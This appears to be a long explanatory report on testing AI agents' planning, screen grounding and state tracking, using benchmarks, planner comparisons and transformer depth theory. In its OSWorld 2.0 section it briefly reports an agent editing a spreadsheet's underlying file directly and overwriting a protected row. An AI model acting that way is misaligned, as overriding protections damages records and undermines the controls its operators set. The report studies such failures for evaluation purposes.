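Lawsen's better argument about the Hanoi result comes from asking models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Several wrote a correct one in nearly every trial, though there were few trials. The models may remember this program, so writing it shows that they have the method but not that they can plan. Since supplying the method made no difference, they seem to fail at carrying out a known plan, as in the dictionary experiment by Sinha and colleagues.

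The other major objection concerns River Crossing, where actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. If the boat holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues, the Apple researchers, had included such cases and counted them as failures. Lawsen is right about these, and the revised paper leaves them out. Shojaee and colleagues answer that the models they tested mostly failed at three pairs, which need only 11 crossings, and the objection doesn't affect that result.

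A different model did much better on the solvable cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with two or three pairs and a boat for two, and could even move 100 pairs with a boat for four. The large problem has a simple solution, in which one pair stays in the boat and ferries the others across one pair at a time, which takes 197 crossings. The model did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences work. A test that makes problems harder only by making them longer may therefore measure how long a model can keep following a simple procedure rather than how well it plans.

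### Frontier models against classical planners

The most demanding comparison so far is *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* by Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, first published in November 2025 and extended to newer models by May 2026. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains from an international planning competition, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. Each model had one attempt per problem and no tools, while each planner had 30 minutes on one processor core. A program called VAL checked the models' plans.

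| System | Solved with normal names, out of 360 | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Language models can now clearly solve planning problems of this kind, although a lead of 11 problems is small. The models produced several valid plans of more than 200 steps. Renaming still lowers performance, though much less in newer models, which also compensate by reasoning more. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, used far more reasoning tokens on renamed problems. QwQ-32B, a smaller open model, typically needed 15,000 to 20,000 tokens to solve a renamed Blocksworld problem, according to *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026).

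A model can sometimes recognise a familiar puzzle even when its names are replaced with random ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro's chain of thought showed that it often recognised four of the eight domains from their structure alone. Recognition doesn't seem to explain its success, though, because random names reduced its score no more in the other four domains (from 141 to 134 problems solved) than in those it recognised (from 104 to 97).

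Results varied widely between domains, which the totals don't show. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems in a domain about collecting spanners to tighten nuts, where the same pattern of actions repeats. It solved only 16 of 45 in Rovers, where several vehicles have to coordinate, while LAMA solved 34. In Blocksworld, it often put every block on the table and then built the towers from scratch, which always works and needs little search. Similarly, an agent may do well on the supplier task by following a general procedure but fail on a case like Harlow, where doing things in the usual order leads to a dead end.

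Results from later in 2026 are mixed. *PDDLCoder* (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Flash, planning directly, beat most methods that translate a problem for a planner, but still struggled as the number of objects grew. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026), direct planning did well in some domains and much worse in others.

### Choosing one legal move at a time

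In all these tests, a model can fail because it loses track of the state while writing its plan. Schepanowski and Ling (2025) tried to remove that difficulty in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*. They used the 8-puzzle, in which eight numbered tiles slide around a three-by-three grid until they are in order. When models had to write the whole solution at once, GPT-5 with reasoning did best, solving 30% of the 50 puzzles on its first attempt. Models often failed by making invalid moves.

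In the next experiment, the software kept track of the board. Every call to the model included the current board, the legal moves and the previous move. The model picked a legal move, the software applied it, and this repeated for up to 50 moves. A run also ended if the board returned to an earlier position.

None of the four models solved any puzzles. GPT-5 looped in every run, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 92% of runs and Llama 3.1 8B in 86%. GPT-5 mini usually avoided loops, but it made nearly 47 moves on average and brought the tiles only about six squares closer to their places.

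The researchers kept track of the current board for the models, so losing track of it can't explain these failures, which leaves a failure to plan. But the models could not see which boards they had already visited or carry a plan over from one call to the next. A model might find a good route, make the first move, and then find a different route that leads back. This may be why GPT-5 did worse here than when it wrote the whole solution. A fairer test of planning would let the model keep its plan and see the earlier boards, as most harnesses do. The models are also from 2025 or earlier, so the result is weak evidence about those a firm would use now.

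### Words prepared in advance

Researchers can also look for planning inside a model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming couplets. Before the model began the second line, its internal activity already represented possible rhymes, such as "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead.

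This is good evidence that the model chose a word in advance and wrote towards it, even though it produces text one token at a time. It is weaker evidence about planning in agents, because nothing outside the model can block a rhyme or change the line before it is finished, and a poor choice results only in a poor line. An agent's plan depends on preconditions in an environment that other people can change, and it may have to hold for hundreds of steps.

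### A planning test for the supplier task

To test planning, the firm needs a test copy of the accounts and a written list of the preconditions and effects of about ten commands. The list would include the rules about approval and merging, and a rule that lets the agent withdraw an approval if the supplier has no invoices.

1. The tester prepares 40 problems with different starting records. A classical planner confirms that each has a solution and finds the length of the shortest plan. Ten more problems have no solution, and the agent should say so.
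2. The agent writes a complete plan before it acts. A checker reports the first command whose preconditions fail, or any part of the goal that the plan misses.
3. In a new session, the agent gets the same problems with random names for the commands, facts and suppliers. The names should be short, to limit copying mistakes.
4. In a separate run, the agent receives a correct plan and only has to carry it out.
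5. In another run, the agent carries out its own plan, and a script changes the accounts halfway through. For example, the bookkeeper approves Harlow Printing just before the merge. The agent can still reach the goal, but only by withdrawing the approval first.

To test replanning, the obstacle has to make the rest of the old plan unworkable. *PlanU* (2025) used a milder disturbance, in which each Blocksworld action had a 20% chance of doing nothing. An agent that carried out an eight-step plan without checking the results would succeed only 17% of the time ($0.8^8$), but one that noticed a failed action could repeat it, so this tests checking more than replanning.

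If an agent fails after the obstacle, the tester should start a new session from the changed accounts with the same goal. Here is an invented set of results:

| Condition | Problems solved, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Complete plan, normal names | 34 |
| Complete plan, random names | 17 |
| Correct plan supplied, normal names | 39 |
| Obstacle halfway, normal names | 12 |
| New session from the changed accounts, normal names | 31 |

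This agent carries out a correct plan almost without error. Its own plans depend heavily on familiar names, so the firm should be careful if the new system has unusual rules. The last two rows show that the agent can usually solve the changed problem but often fails to do so mid-task. It may not notice the change, or it may notice and continue with the old plan anyway. The tester can find out which by telling the agent about the change. If the agent then recovers, telling it to recheck the remaining steps after any unexpected result may be enough.

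### When to use an external planner

If the rules are fully known and the goal is precise, a classical planner is usually the better choice. Any plan it returns is valid under those rules, and it typically needs only seconds on one processor core, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory. Corrêa and colleagues also note that planners still have a decisive advantage when the task requires the shortest plan.

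A language model can translate a plain request into the planner's format. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested this on goals that video game testers had written informally. Each of the six models translated more than 92% of the goals correctly, and the best reached 96%. The errors came from ambiguous wording and from gaps in the description of the game. A planner can't detect such errors and may return a valid plan for the wrong goal, so someone should read the translated goal before the agent acts.

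A model can also write a planning program for a whole domain. In *GenePlan* (2026), programs that GPT-4o models wrote and improved over many rounds scored 0.91 for plan quality, close to Fast Downward's 0.93. Removing the meaningful names still made the models much worse at writing working programs.

A firm that uses both a model and a planner has to decide which problems to give each. Debnath and colleagues found that a decades-old formula very accurately ranks problems by the length of their shortest plan. But the best division of work depended more on the model's record of success than on this measure of difficulty, so the firm should look at how its agent has done on similar problems.

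A planner is no help when nobody can write down the rules, when important facts are hidden, or when the goal requires judgement. It can put approvals, merges and invoices in the right order, but it can't decide whether the two Harlow companies are the same firm. If the bookkeeper changes the records, the planner needs an updated state before it can plan again. A verifier depends on the same information, so if the written rules don't mention that merging deletes old invoices, a plan can pass every check and still delete them.

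## Testing whether words and actions refer to the right things

Even when a planner returns a valid plan for approving Harlow Printing, an agent can carry it out on Harlow Print Ltd and approve the wrong company. This is a failure of grounding, a word that researchers use for at least three things: whether a system's symbols mean anything to it, whether it matches a description to the right object, and whether it knows which actions are possible in its present situation. The second is the most important for the supplier task. A good result on one of the three is weak evidence about the others.

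### Do the symbols mean anything?

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described what he called the symbol grounding problem. His example was someone who knows no Chinese trying to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every entry explains symbols with more symbols, so the learner never finds out what any of them refers to. Harnad concluded that symbols must at some point connect to something outside language, such as perception.

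Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied this reasoning to language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, which van Duijn and colleagues retell, two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and eventually takes one person's place. Its small talk is convincing, but it fails when the other person asks for help against a bear, because it has never had access to the things the words refer to. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, however large it becomes.

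One reply is that text reflects much of the structure of the world. Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave GPT-3 a few examples of direction words in a grid written out as text. The model then used other direction words correctly, even when they rotated the grid, but not when they scrambled which word went with which direction. GPT-3 had apparently learned from text how the directions relate to each other, and needed only a few examples to apply them to a new grid. The octopus might likewise need very little contact with the islands to use what it had learned.

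The other reply is that models no longer resemble the octopus, because they receive images, and an agent that deletes a file and then can't open it gets feedback on its use of the word "delete". Van Duijn and colleagues agree that this weakens the argument but add that the feedback mostly arrives as text in the context window and changes the weights only if developers train on it. They know of no test of whether acting changes how a model represents meaning.

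If the octopus argument applies to agents, they should talk fluently about a task but fail when success depends on the particular things in front of them. That looked about right in 2024, when people completed about 72% of the tasks in XLANG Lab's *OSWorld*, a test that uses real desktop software, and the best model completed 12%. Models did worse mainly because they had trouble locating things on the screen and knowing how to operate the programs. By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% on a revised version of the test, so the prediction has failed for short desktop tasks. This doesn't refute the philosophical claim, which concerns systems trained on text alone, because these models also learn from images.

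GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the solution was a likely sentence, but only 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one, according to work by McCoy and others cited by Van Duijn and colleagues. Newer reasoning models do much better, though the effect hasn't disappeared. An agent might similarly read an unusual company name as a more common one, so tests should include some real names that look like misspellings.

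### From a description to a click

To open a supplier's record, an agent has to locate "Harlow Printing" on the screen. The harness sends the model a screenshot. It may also send an accessibility tree, a structured list of the page's buttons, fields and labels, as *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes for OSWorld. The model responds with a command, such as a click at specific pixel coordinates. In *Work2Skill*'s (2026) set-up, an adapter converts these coordinates to positions on the actual screen, performs the click and returns a new screenshot.

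Suppose the model receives the screen image at half its original width and height, so that a 24-pixel row in the supplier list is only 12 pixels high. If the model aims for the middle of the row, a vertical error of more than six pixels selects the next supplier. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) cites AppAgent, a smartphone agent, as an example of an agent that can identify the right element and still miss it by a small distance. Choosing an entry from the accessibility tree avoids this error, but the tree may contain 30 buttons called "Edit", and the agent still has to work out which one belongs to Harlow Printing.

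Pointing benchmarks test one part of this process. ScreenSpot-Pro gives the model a screenshot and a description of a target, and the score is the share of 1,581 examples in which the model points to the target, according to *AutoGUIWorld* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra and 76.9% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If each click had a 7.3% chance of missing and any miss made the task fail, an agent would have only about an even chance of completing a nine-click task. Agents complete much longer tasks, so either most screens are easier than those in the benchmark or agents correct many of their misses.

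A full task also requires the agent to decide which object it needs, find the page containing that object and notice if the object has changed. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divides more than 300 desktop tasks into over 2,800 subgoals, so evaluators can distinguish misplaced clicks from actions unrelated to the current subgoal. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on OSWorld-Pro and 83.4% on OSWorld. The supplier firm needs to make the same distinction, because more accurate pointing won't help an agent that has chosen the wrong company.

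### OSWorld 2.0 and its two scores

*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, June 2026) has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes for the original OSWorld. The researchers built 31 websites for it, including email, banking and team chat, to control their contents. In some tasks, new messages arrive while the agent is working, and in others the agent has to ask a simulated user for missing information. Agents work from screenshots and have up to 500 steps. The score depends on the final state of the files and websites, with an average of 27 checkpoints per task.

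The benchmark reports both full completion, the share of tasks in which every checkpoint passes, and a partial score, which according to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* is the average fraction of checkpoints that pass in each task. The two can differ widely. If every task had 27 checkpoints and an agent passed each with 95% probability, independently of the others, its partial score would be 95%, but it would fully complete only $0.95^{27}$, or 25%, of its tasks.

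In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best results, with 20.6% full completion and a partial score of 54.8%. In September, OpenAI reported a partial score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, which is not comparable with the 20.6% for full completion. The 72.6% also comes from an August release of the benchmark and covers only the tasks that work without internet access.

*RSIAgent* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) counts 82 tasks in this offline subset and lists both scores for Claude Opus 5. The model fully completed 34.7% of the tasks, and its partial score is only 2.4 points below Astra's. Astra's full completion rate might therefore be above a third, but OpenAI doesn't report it.

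| Model | Tasks | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | All 108, June release | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 82 offline, August release | 34.7% | 70.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82 offline, August release | not reported | 72.6% |

These task sets are easy to mix up. Zhu and colleagues list Opus 4.8's June figures under the offline subset in their own comparison.

The best later result is on the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Computer Use*, where Opus 5 ranked first on 23 November 2026 with 44.3% full completion and a partial score of 77.7%. A second entry for Opus 5, with the same listed settings, has 31.4% and 68.3%, and the leaderboard doesn't explain the difference. Partial scores for one model also vary with the set-up. Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2.0* lists 62.6%, 62.7% and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A gap of two or three points is therefore not a good reason to choose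 one agent over another.

Current agents are clearly better than those of June, but the best still leave more than half of these tasks unfinished. Ellis (2026) reports in *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks* that agents also fall well short of people on a newer benchmark of long tasks across six kinds of computer, phone and web environment.

XLANG Lab's analysis of the June runs attributes most failures to causes other than basic clicking. In one task, the agent has to record approved purchases while new messages change the rules. One message overrides an earlier rule, and a later correction changes the budget and the permitted vendors. Agents often kept using the old information, which *OSWorld 2.0* calls "stale grounding". This is also a failure of state tracking, because the agent's word "budget" still refers to a figure that no longer applies. In the same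 task, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding new ones. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet's structure intact but missed one person's approval.

In another task, a pop-up keeps moving around a booking page. The agent identifies the close button correctly in the screenshot, but the button has moved by the time the click arrives. An equally slow model with better vision would fail in the same way. This also explains why some tasks are easy for people and hard for agents. Of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour, only 11% were easy for the agents tested.

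### Which actions are possible here

An agent can identify an object correctly and still choose an action that can't work. SayCan, a system that Google researchers published in 2022, was an early attempt to prevent this in robots. The robot had a fixed list of skills, such as picking up a sponge. A language model estimated how useful each skill would be for the instruction, and a second model, trained on the robot's own experience, estimated whether the skill would succeed from the robot's present position. The robot then chose the skill with the highest product:

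$$\text{score} = P(\text{useful} \mid \text{instruction}) \times P(\text{possible} \mid \text{present state})$$

Suppose someone has spilled a drink, and the sponge is on a counter across the room. With invented numbers, the choice might look like this:

| Skill | Useful | Possible here | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Go to the counter | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Pick up the vacuum cleaner | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

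The language model alone would choose to pick up the sponge, and the robot would close its hand on nothing. When the choice is based on the product, the robot goes to the counter first. There, its chance of picking up the sponge might rise to 0.8, which gives that skill a score of 0.48, so the robot picks it up. The same calculation works in accounting software. "Merge" may be the most useful command for a duplicate supplier, but its score is zero while the record is locked, so the agent should choose "Withdraw approval".

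The method depends on estimates of what is possible, and a new accounting system comes with none. An agent can try to learn them by practising. Zhu and colleagues had agents built on GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 explore software before a test and write down which actions worked under which conditions. This raised the share of OSWorld 2.0's offline tasks completed in full from 37.8% to 42.7%, or from 31 tasks to 35. However, the agents knew the test task when they chose their practice exercises, so the gain may be smaller for work that isn't described to them in advance.

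Vision-language-action models, such as Google DeepMind's RT-2 from 2023, combine SayCan's two estimates in one network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. These models can respond to details that a fixed list of skills leaves out. But they don't output a separate estimate of which actions are possible, so a tester has to change the scene and watch what the robot does.

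A general model can also control a robot by writing code. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tested nine language models this way on a simulated humanoid robot, as Laurente-Ticong describes in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*. Each model had five practice runs per task before being tested in rooms with changed layouts and lighting. All nine got full marks for walking around packages in a warehouse, but none put any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed only five dishes in the rack. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 attempts across ten tasks.

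The contrast suggests that the models were far better at finding their way to objects than at judging what the robot's hand would do to them. In a separate trial, Artificial Analysis told the models that a dish was fragile, and seven of the nine broke it at least once. The warning didn't reliably lead to a gentle grip. The trial doesn't show whether the models chose the wrong force or the controls were too crude to carry out a good choice.

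A model's success can depend heavily on the controls it is given. In an experiment by Robocurve, a version of Astra directed physical robot arms to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in five of ten attempts with the original controls, and in all ten with controls that let it adjust the speed and send several commands at once. The median time fell from 16.6 minutes to four. Ten attempts are few, but the result is a reason to try different controls before attributing failures to the model.

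### Catching the wrong record

The supplier firm can find grounding errors by changing the page while keeping the task the same. In a test copy of the new system, the tester first swaps two buttons, such as "Merge" and "Archive". An agent that reads the labels will still click "Merge", while one that relies on a remembered position will archive the supplier. The tester then moves the rows, either by sorting the list differently or by having a new supplier appear at the top just after the harness takes a screenshot. The new supplier pushes every other row down, so an agent that clicks without looking again will click the wrong company.

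The hardest variation puts Harlow Print Ltd and Harlow Printing in neighbouring rows, with the same town and similar bank details but different tax numbers. The instruction identifies the company by its tax number. An agent that picks between the two at random will get about 20 of 40 edits right, so a score of 24 would be little better than guessing. If the agent does much better when the two records are far apart on the page, it probably has trouble pointing to the right row. If the distance makes no difference, it is more likely to be confusing the two companies.

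The only way to tell whether the edit was correct is to check the accounts. An agent that changed the wrong record will usually still report success, because it mistook that record for the right one. *HybridCUA* (2026) likewise never counts a model's declaration that it has finished when scoring. The checker should compare every supplier record before and after the run, because a misplaced edit damages a record that nobody asked the agent to change.

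To locate the cause, the harness should also record which supplier the agent names before each action and which element is under the click.

| Supplier the agent names | Record that changes | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | No grounding error |
| Wrong | The one it named | It matched the description to the wrong company |
| Right | A neighbouring one, and the page had not moved | It missed the target |
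| Right | A neighbouring one, and the page had moved | It acted on an old screenshot |

Without such a record, a grounding error can look like a planning error. Under the approval rules from the planning test, for example, an invoice needs an approved supplier, and an approved record can't be merged. Harlow Printing is ready for approval, but Harlow Print Ltd still has a duplicate. The agent makes a valid plan to approve Harlow Printing, enter its invoice, and then merge Harlow Print Ltd with its duplicate. But its first click lands one row too high and approves Harlow Print Ltd.

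The system now rejects the invoice because Harlow Printing isn't approved, and rejects the merge because Harlow Print Ltd is locked. Someone reading the error messages would conclude that the agent had done the steps in the wrong order, by trying to enter an invoice before approving the supplier and by approving another supplier before merging it. They would probably give the agent a better plan, but the agent would still make the same inaccurate click.

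The tester can tell the two apart by running the agent's written plan through a checker, using the supplier ID numbers the agent intended. If the plan passes, its steps were in the right order and the fault came later. Rerunning the task with commands that accept only an ID number should then remove both errors. If the errors remain, the agent is either choosing the wrong ID or planning badly, and the tester can tell which from the supplier the agent names before each command.

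## Judging whether a limit lies in the transformer's design

Suppose the tests so far show that an agent clicks accurately and plans well, but loses track of the supplier records after a few hundred changes. The firm could wait for a better-trained version of the model, unless the fault lies in the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. Critics most often blame its fixed number of processing steps for each token and its weights, which normally stay the same during use. If a feature of the design causes a failure, more training won't remove it, but a design without that feature should.

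### A fixed number of steps per token

A transformer passes every token through a stack of layers. Each layer combines what the layer below computed for that token and for earlier tokens, so information moves up one layer at a time. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a longer input gives the model more to process in parallel but doesn't add sequential steps. A model with 80 layers gets 80 such steps before it produces its next token.

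This could matter for state tracking, where each change acts on the result of the one before. Suppose cups A to E stand in positions 1 to 5, and someone swaps positions 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 2 and 4:

$$ABCDE \to CBADE \to CBEDA \to CDEBA$$

Cup A ends up in position 5. If the first two swaps happen in the opposite order, it ends up in position 3. Other kinds of change are easier to track. To find out whether a light is on after many flips of a switch, a model only has to count the flips, which it can do all at once, and check whether the total is odd or even.

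*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) uses tracking swaps among five objects as its standard hard case. With four objects, the problem breaks down into simpler ones that resemble counting, but with five it doesn't. A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth can solve. Tracking five objects is among the hardest problems in NC¹, a class that contains TC⁰. Most researchers believe that NC¹ is strictly larger, but nobody has proved it.

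If they do differ, no transformer can answer immediately and be right about every sequence of swaps. This result applies to sequences that grow without limit while the number of layers stays fixed, and it assumes that the precision of the numbers inside the model grows only slowly with the length of the input. It also concerns the worst case, so a transformer that gets almost every sequence right would still count as failing. He and colleagues remove the worst-case condition for a close variant of the cup problem that has 60 possible arrangements. On long enough random sequences, a transformer without a chain of thought does no better than guessing.

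### How many changes are too many

"Long enough" may be far longer than a firm needs. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, show that a transformer doesn't have to apply the swaps one by one. It can combine neighbouring swaps into pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. Eight swaps take three rounds, and doubling the number adds only one. Their construction needs four layers per round and five more, so $d$ layers are enough for at least

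$$n = 2^{(d-9)/4}$$

changes. That gives about 54 changes for 32 layers and 220,000 for 80. (The paper's introduction gives roughly twice these numbers, but these follow from its formula.) Tracking five cups through 3,200 swaps would take 53 layers.

Merrill and Sabharwal also trained small transformers on 100 million sequences of this kind. According to the line they fitted to the results, a network with six layers stays at least 95% accurate for up to about 23 changes, and one with 24 layers for up to about 310. Doubling the network's width added only seven changes. The trained networks were therefore nearly as efficient as the theoretical solution, and depth limited them as the theory predicts.

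The construction assumes a fixed, manageable set of possible states. Five cups have 120 arrangements, but 400 supplier records can be in vastly more states, so these layer counts don't apply directly to the accounts. They still show that it is hasty to blame a transformer's fixed depth for a failure after a few dozen changes.

### Writing the steps down

A chain of thought gets around the limit because each token the model writes becomes part of its next input and goes through all the layers again. If the model writes out the arrangement after every swap, each pass only has to apply one swap. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves that a model can solve any problem with a fixed set of states if it writes a number of steps proportional to the length of the input. Writing a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of the length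 adds little.

At ten tokens per arrangement, a chain of thought would need 32,000 tokens to track 3,200 swaps, whereas extra layers could do the same work in 12 rounds. But a chain of thought can grow with the problem, while developers fix the number of layers before training.

A study by He and colleagues tested whether a model's answers depend on the content of its chain of thought. Small transformers trained to write out each intermediate result solved sequences of every length tested, from 8 to 128. When the researchers erased the chain before the answer, accuracy fell to chance, and putting filler text in its place didn't help. On MATH-500 and AIME, two sets of mathematics problems, erasing the chain lowered the accuracy of openly available reasoning models by 52 to 82 percentage points, but shuffling its sentences didn't lower it. The mathematics results are weaker evidence of a design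 limit, because nobody knows how well the best possible transformer could do on these problems without a chain. A model trained to rely on a chain may also answer badly without one simply because of that training.

A long chain eventually fills the context window. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, analyse models that periodically write a summary and continue from it alone. The window then needs room only for the current state of the problem, which for the cups is a single arrangement. In their Sudoku experiment, small models with summaries reliably solved very hard puzzles, while models of the same size without summaries failed once the context grew past a certain length. Larger models handled longer contexts, but raising the precision from 16 to 32 bits made almost no difference, so limited precision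 doesn't seem to have been the practical obstacle here, although it matters in the proofs.

An agent also writes commands and reads their results, so over three days it gets a huge number of forward passes. The depth limit applies when a harness gives the model a long log of changes and the model must write the next command immediately. In the supplier task, the agent can usually avoid this limit by opening the current record.

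### Designs that carry a state forward

Recurrent networks, an older family of designs, keep a state $h$ and update it at every token, so $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$. The number of sequential steps therefore grows with the length of the text. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal found that a simple recurrent network with a single layer could learn to track permutations of five objects. But each update depends on the one before, which makes such networks slow to train.

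State-space models such as S4 and Mamba avoid the wait by using a linear update:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$$

A computer can combine many of these updates at once. However, S4 uses the same matrix $A$ for every token, and Mamba uses a diagonal one, which rescales each number in the state separately and so can't exchange two of them, as a swap requires. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal prove that both designs share the transformer's limit, and in their experiments both had the same trouble with permutations.

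A recurrent design called DeltaNet uses the matrix $A = I - \beta kk^\top$, where the network chooses the vector $k$ and the number $\beta$ for each token. To swap positions 1 and 3, it can use $k = (1, 0, -1, 0, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. For those two positions, the matrix is then

$$\beta = 2: \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad \beta = 1: \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

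With $\beta = 2$, the contents change places, but with $\beta = 1$, both positions end up with the average, and the information about which cup was where is lost. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) allow $\beta$ to go up to 2, but note that the recurrent layers in Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5 don't have this extension. A buyer therefore can't assume that a model described as "recurrent" is good at tracking changes.

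Even these limits depend on the assumptions behind the proofs. *M²RNN* (2026) repeats an earlier result that linear recurrent networks restricted in this way can't tell odd from even. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) points out that the earlier proof assumes exact arithmetic. Real networks round their numbers, and the rounding can make a network alternate between two states, which is enough to tell odd from even.

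More powerful designs are usually slower. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that for texts of 64,000 to a million tokens, a fully non-linear recurrent network probably needs 16 to 20 times as many sequential steps as a transformer, even with ideal hardware. For linear designs such as DeltaNet, the factor is about three. But *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear designs can do worse than non-linear ones when some of the changes are hidden, as the bookkeeper's edits are hidden from the agent in the supplier task.

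Recurrent networks also have trouble recalling exact details from a long text, because their state has a fixed size. Hybrids therefore mix recurrent layers with ordinary attention. Olmo Hybrid, which has seven billion weights, uses recurrent layers in place of three quarters of the attention layers in Olmo 3, a comparable transformer. It matched Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% less training text. On a long-context test with 64,000 tokens, it scored 76.9 against the transformer's 70.9 when both used the same method to extend their context, and 85.0 with a newer method. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) proves, without relying on a conjecture, that hybrids need less written working than transformers on some problems.

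### The same design after different training

The clearest way to separate the effects of design from those of training is to keep one fixed and vary the other. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* does this with StateBench, a benchmark that covers four kinds of change. The researchers trained small networks on sequences of 8 to 256 changes and tested them on sequences of up to 64,000. They also tested four leading commercial models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, without special training.

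| Kind of change | Supplier example | Small transformer, trained on the task | Small DeltaNet-type network, trained on the task | Leading models, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set once | A tax number that never changes | Worse beyond training lengths | Solved at all lengths | Strong |
| Overwritten | A new bank account replaces the old one | Worse beyond training lengths | Solved at all lengths | Strong |
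| Updated from its own value | A balance rises with each invoice | Worse beyond training lengths | Solved at all lengths | Chance by 10,000 to 64,000 tokens |
| Exchanged | Two suppliers' bank accounts change places | Not fully learned | Solved to about ten times the training length | Chance by 10,000 to 64,000 tokens |

The two small networks had the same size and kind of training, so the last row of the table shows a difference between designs. Another comparison shows the effect of training. A DeltaNet-type network of the same design and size, with 275 million weights, was trained on ordinary text instead and did no better than chance on exchanges at any length. The design could track exchanges, but the network had not learned to do so from ordinary text. Olmo Hybrid, which is far larger and also has a suitable design, failed in the same way.

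The same paper proves that an idealised transformer can handle this kind of change at any length, so the commercial models' trouble with running balances doesn't follow from fixed depth either. A model that writes down the balance after each invoice, or runs a short program, avoids the fixed-depth limit anyway.

Pretrained models also did much better when the changes appeared as "magic numbers" hidden in a text, a format common in long-context tests, than when they appeared as instructions for spreadsheet cells. Both versions had the same structure, so a depth limit can explain little of the difference. The supplier firm should test its agent with sequences that look like its own spreadsheets.

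To test whether a limit lies in the transformer's design, the tester can write sequences of 10, 40, 160 and 640 changes to the bank accounts of five suppliers. Half the sequences only overwrite accounts, and the other half swap them between suppliers. The model first answers immediately. It then writes down all five accounts after each change and answers again.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
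|---|---|
| It fails on ten exchanges | Training, because the known construction needs only 21 layers for ten |
| It fails on long sequences of both kinds | Trouble recalling details from a long context |
| It fails only on long exchanges, and recovers when it writes down each step | Fixed depth, or no training in doing this without writing |
| It fails even when it writes down each step | Mistakes in carrying out a known procedure |
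| It succeeds in one format and fails in another | Training |

The third result has two possible explanations, and only further training could show which is right. A firm usually can't retrain a commercial model, but it doesn't need to know the answer, because in either case the agent should write down the current state or look it up.

### Why weights stay fixed during use

Fixed weights are a different kind of limit, because nothing in a transformer's design prevents developers from changing them. "Teaching AI to learn", an article in the AI publication *Transformer*, explains why developers normally freeze the weights before release. If every conversation changed the model, malicious users could teach it to be racist, and well-meaning ones could make it forget what it learned earlier. The loss of old knowledge during new training is called catastrophic forgetting, and researchers first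 saw it in small networks more than 35 years ago.

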